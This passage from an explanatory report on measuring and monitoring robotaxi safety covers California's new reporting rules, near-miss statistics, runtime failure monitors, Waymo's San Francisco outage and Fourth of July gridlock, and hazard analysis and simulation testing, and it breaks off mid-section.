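Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July. Companies had to start the other reports 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be 26 August if the rules took effect on the day of adoption. No results from any of the five measures appear to be public yet.

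Under the system-failure rule, companies must report a failure even if a simulation suggests that it would have been harmless. Each entry gives the time, a location precise to about 11 metres and a cause in plain language. But the company decides what counts as a malfunction. If every component works as designed and the planner directs the car towards a closed lane, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. A robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat can't produce an entry at all. Perhaps for that reason, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has companies applying to deploy Level 4 cars report their immobilisations instead of their system failures.

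Immobilisation reports fill a more serious gap. The California State Assembly notes that, until now, the DMV learned about stranded cars only from the news and social media. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority suspected that emergency calls revealed only a fraction of unplanned stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around. The new reports record how long each stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks or was within 50 metres of another stranded car from the same fleet.

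However, the definition could exclude many of the stops in the worst known case, San Francisco's blackout on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, so many of these stops may not have needed a person to drive or retrieve the car. But the reporting form includes an option for cars that moved on a remote assistant's command, so companies may disagree about which stops to include. Counting every stop of over two minutes in a traffic lane would reduce this disagreement.

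The braking reports could help show whether self-driving cars provoke some of the rear-end crashes they suffer. Each entry records what the ADS identified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as an option, so a car that often brakes for shadows should stand out. But companies don't have to report hard braking by robotaxis in service, and even for test cars, the 35 mph condition excludes most of the streets where people walk, including the 25 mph street.

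Sudden stops can injure people without a collision. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a TechCrunch report that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash, and that hard braking was the most common cause. A low count of hard stops isn't necessarily good, because a car that fails to brake for a child doesn't add to it. The mileage reports don't separate roads by speed limit, so nobody can use them to calculate hard stops per mile on the roads where hard stops count.

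Unlike the other measures, a notice of noncompliance records a trained observer's opinion. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for priority because the driving seemed dangerous. There is no set penalty. The number of notices depends on how many officers are watching, so an increase could mean that the cars are driving worse, that more of the cars are on the road, or that the police have become more familiar with the form.

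### Two measures of a near miss

Researchers can also measure how close two road users came to colliding. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before they would hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. When one vehicle is following another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 11 metres per second is 12 metres behind a van travelling at 5, the gap is closing at 6 metres per second and the TTC is two seconds. California's braking reports include the distance and closing speed at the moment braking was triggered, so anyone with the reports could calculate the TTC.

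Post-encroachment time (PET) applies when two road users' paths cross. It is the time between the first one leaving the shared area and the second one reaching it. If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path when the car is 13.2 metres from the place where she crossed, and the car continues at 11 metres per second, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Unlike TTC, PET is calculated from what both road users did and requires no assumption about what would have happened next.

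Both measures miss some dangerous driving. A car three metres behind another at the same speed has no TTC, because the gap isn't closing, but it would probably hit the car in front if that car braked hard. A car that passes ten centimetres from a stationary crossing guard has neither a TTC nor a PET, because it wasn't on course to hit him and their paths didn't cross. Neither measure identifies who caused the danger. A TTC of one second could result from the ADS following too closely or from someone else cutting in.

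The public has little near-miss data on robotaxis. Companies could calculate both measures from their object tracks, but Arizona's lawmakers rejected a bill that would have made them report near misses to regulators, according to SFist (2026).

### Forecasting crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so it would be useful to predict crashes from near misses. Extreme-value statistics offers a way to do this. It was developed for problems such as estimating the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. It uses only the most extreme observations, because ordinary ones provide little information about the tail of the distribution.

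For PET, a researcher first chooses a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and treats everything below it as a near miss. A collision corresponds to a PET of zero, so it lies *y* = 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold. The probability that a near miss is that extreme is approximately

$$P = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale *σ* describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a collision, and the shape *ξ* describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down. The researcher estimates both from the near misses. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *e*<sup>−*y*/*σ*</sup>.

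Suppose a junction has 100 near misses a month and *σ* is 0.2 seconds. The forecast then depends enormously on *ξ*:

| *ξ* | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0001% | About 870 years |
| 0 | 0.055% | 18 months |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | Under 3 months |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1, so a month of data could be consistent with all three rows. Recording for longer reduces the error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of near misses.

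The evidence that such forecasts work is encouraging but limited. In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used PET to predict right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. Their estimates had a promising relationship with the junctions' crash histories but were very uncertain because the observation periods were short. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied the method to recordings of cars on the road and found that the result depended heavily on how they measured the threat.

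No robotaxi company seems to have published a forecast of this kind and then checked it against its later crashes. A company would also have to show that its near misses and crashes have the same causes. If the near misses involve pedestrians whom the car detected slightly late, and the crashes involve pedestrians it never detected, then the near misses are of very little use for predicting the crashes. A software update can change how often both happen and why, so data from before the update may no longer apply.

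### CNN's count of dangerous manoeuvres

In June 2026, CNN published an analysis of what Waymo's cars do wrong. SFist reports that CNN's journalists collected government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary, they also reviewed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported between January 2025 and April 2026.

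CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had allegedly driven dangerously or obstructed others. Scripps News lists cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and coming within inches of people who were lawfully crossing the street. Others entered construction zones and flooded roads or got in the way of emergency crews. In most of the reported crashes, the Waymo did not seem to be at fault. None of the crashes in which it did seem to be at fault was classified as causing a serious injury. A car can avoid nearly all serious crashes and still regularly do things for which a human driver would lose their licence.

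Waymo replied that it took the feedback seriously and was working on some of the problems, but said they were largely isolated incidents among millions of mostly uneventful rides. It also said it had more than halved its emergency calls about passengers, such as those who fall asleep and don't get out.

A list of incidents is good evidence that a problem exists, but without a denominator it doesn't give a rate. If CNN had found 500 incidents, that would be about two per million of the 271.3 million rider-only miles Waymo had driven by the end of June. But CNN could find only incidents that somebody had filmed or reported, so the true number could be several times higher. Many of the complaints came from San Francisco, which might mean the cars drive worse there or more people there film them. There is also no comparable collection of bad driving by humans on the same streets.

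Austin's public dashboard has the same limitation. When the Dallas Observer (2026) wrote about it, the dashboard showed 31 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in 2026, including two failures to stop for a school bus's stop arm. The city can use the dashboard to spot a recurring problem, but it can't tell from the count alone whether 31 is high or low.

Waymo's millions of rides are also the wrong denominator, because most rides never pass a stopped school bus or a closed lane and so provide no evidence of how the car handles one.

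### Failures per encounter

A better measure is the number of failures divided by the number of times the car faced the situation. Take two invented fleets that each drive a million miles:

| | Fleet A, mostly by day | Fleet B, mostly at night |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses encountered | 50 | 5 |
| Buses passed illegally | 5 | 2 |
| Violations per million miles | 5 | 2 |
| Violations per encounter | 10% | 40% |

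Fleet B is four times as likely to pass the bus per encounter, even though it looks much safer per mile. A city would be making a mistake if it let the fleet drive at school time because of the per-mile figure.

In Atlanta, Waymos passed at least six stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). The company's cars there had driven at most 8.6 million miles by then, so the rate was at least 0.7 per million miles. This rate doesn't show how often the cars failed when they encountered a stopped bus. If they had encountered 600, they failed at least 1% of the time, which would already be bad, but if they had encountered only 12, they failed at least half the time.

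The number of incidents per mile can also fall without the car driving any better. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts 13 such incidents and reports that Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways on 19 May. The fleet kept adding miles on other streets, where it could not enter a closed freeway lane, so entries per mile fell even if the software had not improved. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, after freeway driving resumed. To tell whether the cars had become better or worse at recognising a closed lane, one would need to know how many they came across in each period.

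Small numbers limit this measure as well. If a car has stopped correctly for 100 school buses in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 buses without a failure.

Waymo could count its encounters by searching its logs for school buses. But a car that mistakes a bus for a lorry may drive past it and also log it as a lorry, so the search would leave the worst failures out of both the failure count and the encounter count. Cameras on the buses would provide an independent count and would also record human drivers. When a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin in January, five other vehicles did too, so the human rate may also be high.

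## Monitors that detect trouble while the car is driving

A runtime monitor is software that watches the ADS while it drives and raises an alarm when the ADS is likely to fail. A camera on a school bus can also show that a robotaxi passed illegally, but only after the event. On the 25 mph street, the monitor has less than two seconds to raise the alarm, and the car needs most of that time to brake.

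### Five kinds of monitor

Every monitor compares some signal with a threshold, and each kind has a blind spot:

| Monitor | Signal | Threshold | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and ODD checks | Late sensor messages, temperature, voltage, position on the map, rain, visibility | A fixed limit, such as three missed lidar scans | Wrong data that arrives on time; hazards on permitted roads |
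| Rule check on the planned path | Distance from the path to other objects and the road edge | A minimum gap | Anything the car has not detected |
| Disagreement between models | Differences between two models' lists of objects | A set difference in class, position or size | Errors that both models make |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | How far the current scene is from the training data | A score that few familiar scenes exceed | Familiar scenes that the network handles badly |
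| Failure predictor | The output of a model trained on past failures | A score chosen from recorded driving | New kinds of failure |

Hardware checks are the simplest monitors. If a lidar produces ten scans a second and the alarm requires three missing scans, a car at 11 metres per second travels 3.3 metres before the alarm. An alarm after one missing scan would be faster, but every brief glitch would set it off. A camera with mud on its lens still delivers every image on time, so a check on timing alone would miss the problem. Similarly, ODD checks can't detect that a work crew has closed a lane on a permitted road.

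### A simple checker that can overrule the planner

No developer can test a neural network in every possible scene. Developers can instead leave the complex planner unverified and put a much simpler program between it and the car's controls. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, trace this design, called the Simplex architecture, to a 1998 control-engineering paper. The architecture combines the planner with a basic fallback controller and a checker that decides which of the two drives.

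The planner proposes a path. The checker calculates where the car would be at the next check, and whether the fallback controller could still stop safely from there. If it could, the car follows the planner's path until the next check. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over and brakes. The car can therefore always stop safely, and engineers only have to verify the two simple programs, the checker and the fallback controller.

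The checker must override the planner early enough for the car to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 11 metres per second, and the fallback takes 0.3 seconds to start braking at 6 m/s². The car then needs 13.4 metres to stop. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, the car covers another 1.1 metres between them, so the checker must override the planner when a pedestrian in the car's path is about 14.5 metres away. If it waited until she was 12 metres away, the car would hit her at about 4 metres per second (9 mph).

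This argument holds only if the checker has the pedestrian's position. If the checker uses the same list of objects as the planner and she is missing from that list, it will accept a path straight through her. Giving the checker its own sensor and detection program would help, but it would also make the checker less simple.

A checker also enforces only the rules it contains. Tsai and Hariri tested this in a basic driving simulator by giving the car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A standard Simplex checker, which looked only for physical danger, detected none of these faults. The car completed its mission in 44% of 108 runs, the same as with no checker. Their own monitor simulated each command several steps ahead and also rejected commands that would make the mission impossible. With this monitor, the car succeeded in 73% of runs. On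 the road, a checker that looked only for collisions would let a car drive into a closed but empty lane.

In all 30 of the runs that still failed, the fallback had already taken over. It could only keep to its lane and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. In runs without any faults, the monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands at the look-ahead distance the researchers recommend. On a car that issued one command a second, that would be about five needless interventions a minute. (The success rates in this test are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six runs per setting, so the 8% is a rough figure.)

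### Testing for disagreement and unfamiliar scenes on a real car

In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues fitted two monitors to a Volkswagen ID.3. One compares the objects detected by a camera-based model with those detected by a lidar-based model. The comparison is limited to a zone around the car because the two sensors have different ranges, so their results for distant objects would constantly differ. The zone expands with speed and bends with the steering.

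In a parking lot, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected a few points but did not classify them. When the box entered the zone, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

The full design calls for a majority vote among several models. This version had only two, so when they disagreed it could show only that at least one was wrong. More models would help only if they made different mistakes. If all of them had learned from recordings without overturned lorries, they might all miss one.

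The other monitor looks for unfamiliar images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, can do this. If developers train it only on familiar scenes, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly, so a large error can trigger the alarm. In the test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, the car stopped, and the system saved the recording. After the researchers retrained the perception model with this recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This repeat run was a fairly easy test because the scene was almost the same as the recorded one.

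The evaluation consists of these two staged situations, with no rates for missed dangers or false alarms, although the paper's abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing". The researchers also did not test the planned switch to a backup perception program, which sorts groups of lidar points by shape and treats cylinders as pedestrians. A person lying on the road may not fit that shape, so the backup could perform badly in the scene that activates it.

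Unfamiliar scenes aren't necessarily dangerous. A carnival float may look unlike anything in the training data but be easy to avoid, whereas the car may misjudge an oncoming vehicle at a junction that looks like thousands of others.

### Whether a monitor needs the network's internals

Developers can also train a monitor on recorded failures. Such a monitor might work better if it can read the activity inside the driving network, which contains details that never reach the output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on two tasks.

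In the mapping task, a network called LaneSegNet draws the nearby lanes from camera images. The researchers counted a frame as a failure if the drawn lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the real ones. They averaged only over drawn lanes that they could match to a real lane, so lanes that the network missed were left out. In the planning task, an end-to-end model called VAD outputs a path for the next three seconds. The researchers counted a path as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the one the human driver took.

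The researchers left both driving networks unchanged and trained small monitors to predict these failures. Some monitors received the network's internal activations, while others received only information available outside the network. For mapping, the outside information described the drawn lanes, such as their curvature and confidence. For planning, it consisted of the car's motion, the current driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, a total of 24 numbers compared with 512 internal ones.

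They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one failed frame and one successful frame at random, the AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives the failed frame the higher risk score. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The results come from 4,439 mapping frames and about 5,100 planning frames that the monitors had not been trained on:

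| Information given to the monitor | Mapping | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (plus motion and command for planning) | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The internal activations predicted failures well, but the outputs predicted them better, and adding the activations to the outputs brought no measurable improvement. For mapping, the 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008.

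The planning comparison could be circular, because the researchers use the planned path both to define the failure and to predict it. So they also tested failures that depend on information the output monitor doesn't receive. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the internal monitor scored 0.705 and the output monitor 0.703. For paths that touched the edge of the road when the human driver's did not, the scores were 0.780 and 0.818. These results mostly resolve the concern about circularity, but scores of about 0.70 are weak for the first kind of failure, which matters most to a pedestrian.

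A good score from a monitor that reads internal activations therefore doesn't show that the activations were necessary. Developers should first measure how well a monitor predicts failures from the outputs alone, then test whether adding the activations improves it. If the result holds for other models, a regulator that received only a car's speed, commands and planned paths could predict failures about as well as someone with access to the network. That would be useful, since companies are reluctant to share their networks.

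The internals may still help find the cause of a failure. Motzkus and Bernhard needed them to discover that a car ahead affected GTRS's traffic-light score, which they could not have learned from a risk score. Advani and colleagues also studied only two models and used deliberately small monitors, so a larger monitor might extract more from the activations.

Some of the high scores are less useful than they look, because the monitor is mainly detecting that the car is turning. The researchers also tried to predict when the planned path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

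The study also included detectors of unfamiliar activity inside the networks. For mapping, the best of these scored 0.729. For planning, where the definition of failure was slightly broader and included collisions, they scored 0.500 and 0.526, which made them practically useless. VAD's bad plans apparently did not come from scenes that caused unusual activity in its network.

### Why most alarms are false

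Under the broader definition, 31% of the planning frames in these recordings were failures. If the output monitor flags the riskiest fifth of the frames, about 89% of its alarms are correct, based on the failure rate that Advani and colleagues report for the remaining frames. Dangerous failures are much rarer in a deployed robotaxi, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct there.

Suppose a developer divides driving into ten-second segments, and one in 100,000 contains a failure. A monitor detects 99% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other segments. The probability that an alarm is real is

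$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.001$$

In ten million segments, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 failures but also raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. (The VAD monitor has a higher false-alarm rate and misses more failures. With failures this rare, fewer than one in 5,000 of its alarms would be real.)

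Each car would have a false alarm about every 17 minutes, so a fleet of 1,000 moving cars would produce about one every second. If a remote worker needed 30 seconds to deal with each, false alarms would keep 30 people fully occupied. These workers would also get used to alarms being false, which would leave them less prepared for a real one.

The false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. A developer could also require two monitors to agree. If each had the same error rates and their errors were independent, they would together catch 98% of failures, and one alarm in 11 would be real. But steam from a manhole could easily trigger both, and then the second monitor would do very little to reduce false alarms.

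Uber's one-second pause before braking in Tempe was a crude attempt to solve this problem.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Developers often choose a threshold by trying several on recorded data. Conformal calibration is a way to choose one that comes with a guarantee about the error rate. To limit false alarms to a share *α*, the developer collects the monitor's scores for *n* ordinary segments, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

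$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 999 segments and a limit of 1%, this is the 990th score. If a new ordinary segment comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions, and only ten of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any monitor, however bad, so it doesn't alone show that a monitor is good. A program that outputs random numbers would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would detect only 1% of failures.

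To guarantee a detection rate, the developer has to calibrate the monitor on failures instead. Guaranteeing 99% detection takes at least 99 recorded failures. At one failure per 100,000 segments, collecting them would take about 27,500 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars could drive that much in about seven hours, while a developer with 20 test cars on the road for ten hours a day would need four and a half months. Someone also has to find the failures in the recordings, including those that no monitor flagged.

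The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new segment and the calibration segments could swap places without changing the statistics. It no longer holds when the cars move to a new city, when it first snows, or when a software update changes how they drive. It can also fail from the start if the 999 calibration segments come from only three drives, because segments from the same drive resemble each other.

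Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average. If 80% of driving is by day, a false-alarm rate of 1% could be 0.2% by day and 4.2% at night. The developer can calibrate night driving separately, but cannot do this for every possible situation. Thousands of alarms could also arrive on the same evening, even if the average rate is low.

### From the alarm to the response

The least disruptive response is to slow down. With the fallback controller described above, a car needs 13.4 metres to stop from 25 mph but less than six from 15 mph. A needless slowdown delays the car by a few seconds, so many false alarms are tolerable, provided that the car slows gently enough for the driver behind.

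If the car can safely wait, the ADS can request remote assistance. This is useful when the car meets a strange obstacle or an unclear junction, although the answer may be late or, as with the school bus in Austin, wrong.

As a last resort, the car stops in what is called a minimal risk condition. A lidar failure may well justify stopping, but an unusual-looking parked car does not. How much the stopped car obstructs other road users depends on where it stands and how many other cars have stopped at the same time.

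### San Francisco, December 2025: the same request from hundreds of cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may first ask remote assistance for confirmation. This is a sensible precaution when a single car meets a broken light, and it normally causes only a short wait.

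In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what happened when hundreds of its cars requested help during a traffic signal failure. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

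Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymos driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, while SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals.

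The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

A remote-assistance team can be fairly small if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about eight need it at once, and more than 20 would very rarely do so. A power cut makes the cars need help at the same time, so a team that copes on a normal day can be far too small.

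A queue can also grow quickly once requests exceed the team's capacity. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. At 160 a minute, the queue would grow by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting and a new request would take more than two minutes to reach the front. (Stationary cars don't approach new junctions, so the queue would eventually stop growing, by which time the streets would be full of them.)

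Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He was largely right, because the cars could evidently cross dark junctions and Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. But he spoke before Waymo published its account, and the request procedure was part of the system's design. A car that waits for an answer needs a rule for what to do if none comes. After ten seconds it may be best to keep waiting, but after two minutes in a traffic lane it may be better to cross slowly or pull over.

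Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rule-making to address, which is hard to accept after the delayed ambulance. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined at a city hearing in March to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. Outsiders would need that ratio to judge whether the team could handle another outage.

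Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark traffic signals. Because the alert covers the whole fleet, it can detect a problem that would look minor from any single car. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. This should shorten the queue for remote assistance, but it removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well by themselves.

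### San Francisco, July 2026: robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge caused severe congestion. A disabled Waymo stopped at Lake and Arguello streets, and other Waymos queued behind it instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). The line stretched back into the Presidio, a large park, until human drivers realised the cars ahead weren't going to move and began to overtake them.

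Waiting behind a stationary car is usually right in a traffic jam, because the car will move when the traffic does. Here the car in front was a broken-down Waymo robotaxi, and every Waymo that stopped behind it made the obstruction longer. A human driver could work out that the car was stuck by watching others overtake it. Waymo could have found out more directly, since all of the cars belonged to its fleet.

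Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, had identified this weakness after the December outage, when some robotaxis also blocked one another. It noted that staff might have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if both the software and remote assistance treat each car as independent. If the first car in a line of ten has broken down and a different remote worker handles each car, all ten workers may tell their cars to wait. One person who could see the whole line on a map would send a tow truck to the first car and guide the others around it.

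Some cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. A battery check normally sends a car to charge while it still has enough energy to reach the charger, but this works only if the road is open. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning use 3 kilowatts, a stationary car uses up its last 10 kilowatt-hours in a little over three hours. It then needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

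ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded vehicles, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number at around a dozen. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and said its roadside team had worked quickly to clear the cars. Congestion was clearly part of the cause, but the fireworks display was scheduled in advance, so the company could have kept most of its cars out of the area that evening.

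The new procedure for blackouts would not have helped, because the traffic lights were not the problem. A more general fleet monitor would count how many cars in an area had been stationary for several minutes, whatever the reason, and stop sending cars there when the number passed a threshold. It would have false alarms too, but most would only cause a detour.

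## Searching for failures in simulation before they occur on the road

Long before 4 July 2026, Waymo's engineers could have simulated a broken-down robotaxi with other Waymos queuing behind it, but someone would first have had to think of that scenario. Developers usually start by working out what could go wrong. They then run many simulations to test those ideas and to find failures that nobody thought of.

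### Finding unsafe actions on paper

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding hazards in complex systems. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that checking each part for faults isn't enough, because interactions between parts can make the system unsafe even when every part works as intended.

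*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) divides the method into three steps. Engineers list the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. For a robotaxi, the diagram would show the planner's commands to the brakes and motor, the sensor data coming back, and the messages from remote assistance. Next they take each command and look for ways it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts for this, applied here to the command "move off" in a car that has stopped for a school bus:

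| Prompt | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The command is missing when needed | The bus has left, but the car stays and blocks the lane |
| The command is given when it is unsafe | The car moves off while the stop arm is still out |
| The command comes too early or too late | The car moves off as the arm folds in, with a child still crossing |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The car keeps going after the arm comes out again |

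In the last step, the engineers trace how each unsafe command could arise. The car might move off while the stop arm is out because a lorry hides the arm, or because a remote worker gives the wrong answer, as in Austin. It might also detect the arm but move off for another reason.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software had a feature to stop its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Some cars that were yielding to a school bus drove on because the software calculated that they might be obstructing it or another priority vehicle. The feature had existed for some time, but the fault appeared only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

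An engineer reviewing that release might have tested the new predictions without thinking of school buses. An STPA diagram would have shown that the predictions affect the decision to move off, but it would also have shown hundreds of other connections, and it's much easier to pick out the important one afterwards.

### Harm from a system that works as designed

The main standard for this kind of problem is ISO 21448, from the international standards body ISO (2022). It is a companion to the older ISO 26262, which covers electronic faults such as a broken wire or a crashed processor. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no such fault but has a functional insufficiency, meaning that its specification is inadequate or it doesn't perform well enough. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For example, a camera may be unable to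 see a pedestrian against a low sun because it can only handle a limited range of brightness. That limit is the insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition.

The school-bus fault seems to be an insufficiency of specification, because the software prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped. The standard also covers remote assistance if it can affect the vehicle's decisions, so it would cover the wrong answer in Austin.

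ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a page by a simulation company, says the priority is to discover unknown unsafe scenarios. ASAM's *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD* says the developer has to show that the system behaves safely in the known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. The second part is much harder to show because nobody can list the unknown scenarios.

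The standard suggests STPA as one way to look for triggering conditions. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2024) applies STPA to an example, critically examines its theory and proposes additions to the method. ISO now lists the 2022 edition of the standard as due for revision.

### From an unsafe action to a test

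In scenario-based testing, engineers turn a hazard into a scene with adjustable parameters and a rule for passing the test. For the school bus, they could vary the car's starting distance (five values), the state of the lights and stop arm (four), the traffic behind the car (none, a car or a public bus), the daylight (three) and the remote worker's reply (none, "Yes" or "No"), which gives 540 combinations. Whenever the lights are flashing or the arm is out, the car passes the test only if it stops and stays stopped until the lights are no longer flashing, the arm is folded in and the crossing is clear.

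The simulation includes the public bus because the 2025 fault involved priority vehicles, and a simulation with nothing behind the car might not have triggered it. Engineers should also rerun all 540 cases for every release, including releases that change nothing related to school buses.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parameters. With ten parameters and ten values each, there are ten billion cases. If each takes 30 seconds to simulate, a thousand computers would need over nine years to run them all, so engineers have to choose which cases to run.

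*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* shows one way to choose test cases. To test how Autoware.Universe responds when another vehicle cuts in, the researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They described each by the relative speed and the distance between the vehicles, then calculated how hard the car behind had to brake to avoid a collision. They discarded the trivial and impossible cases and took most of their tests from the more difficult cases that remained.

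Autoware passed the cut-in test but only six of 14 tests overall. It never hit anyone crossing at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of the tests in which somebody crossed elsewhere. The tests were deliberately difficult, so this percentage isn't an estimate of the collision rate on a road. The software had apparently learned or been programmed to handle crosswalks much better than pedestrians in general.

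Part I of the same assessment argues against testing only strange cases, citing a finding that over 90% of self-driving car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions made up 1% of miles driven and 10% of crashes, they would be 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones.

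### Why random simulation takes too long

A developer could instead simulate ordinary traffic at random and count the crashes. If the probability of a crash in one run is *p*, the relative standard error after *n* runs is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For a 10% error, *np* has to be 100, so the developer needs to observe about 100 crashes. At one crash per million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. If each run lasts a minute, a thousand computers would need about ten weeks, and the developer would have to repeat the runs after each software update.

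With fewer runs, there may be no failures to study. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck made by Torc Robotics. They simulated a car cutting in front of the truck 2,000 times, with random errors in the truck's estimate of the car's position. The simulations took 26 hours and produced no collisions. At 95% confidence, the collision probability could still be as high as 0.15% per cut-in, which would be far too high for a truck that meets several cut-ins a day.

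### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a small probability with far fewer runs. The developer makes the dangerous events more common in the simulation, then gives each crash less weight to compensate:

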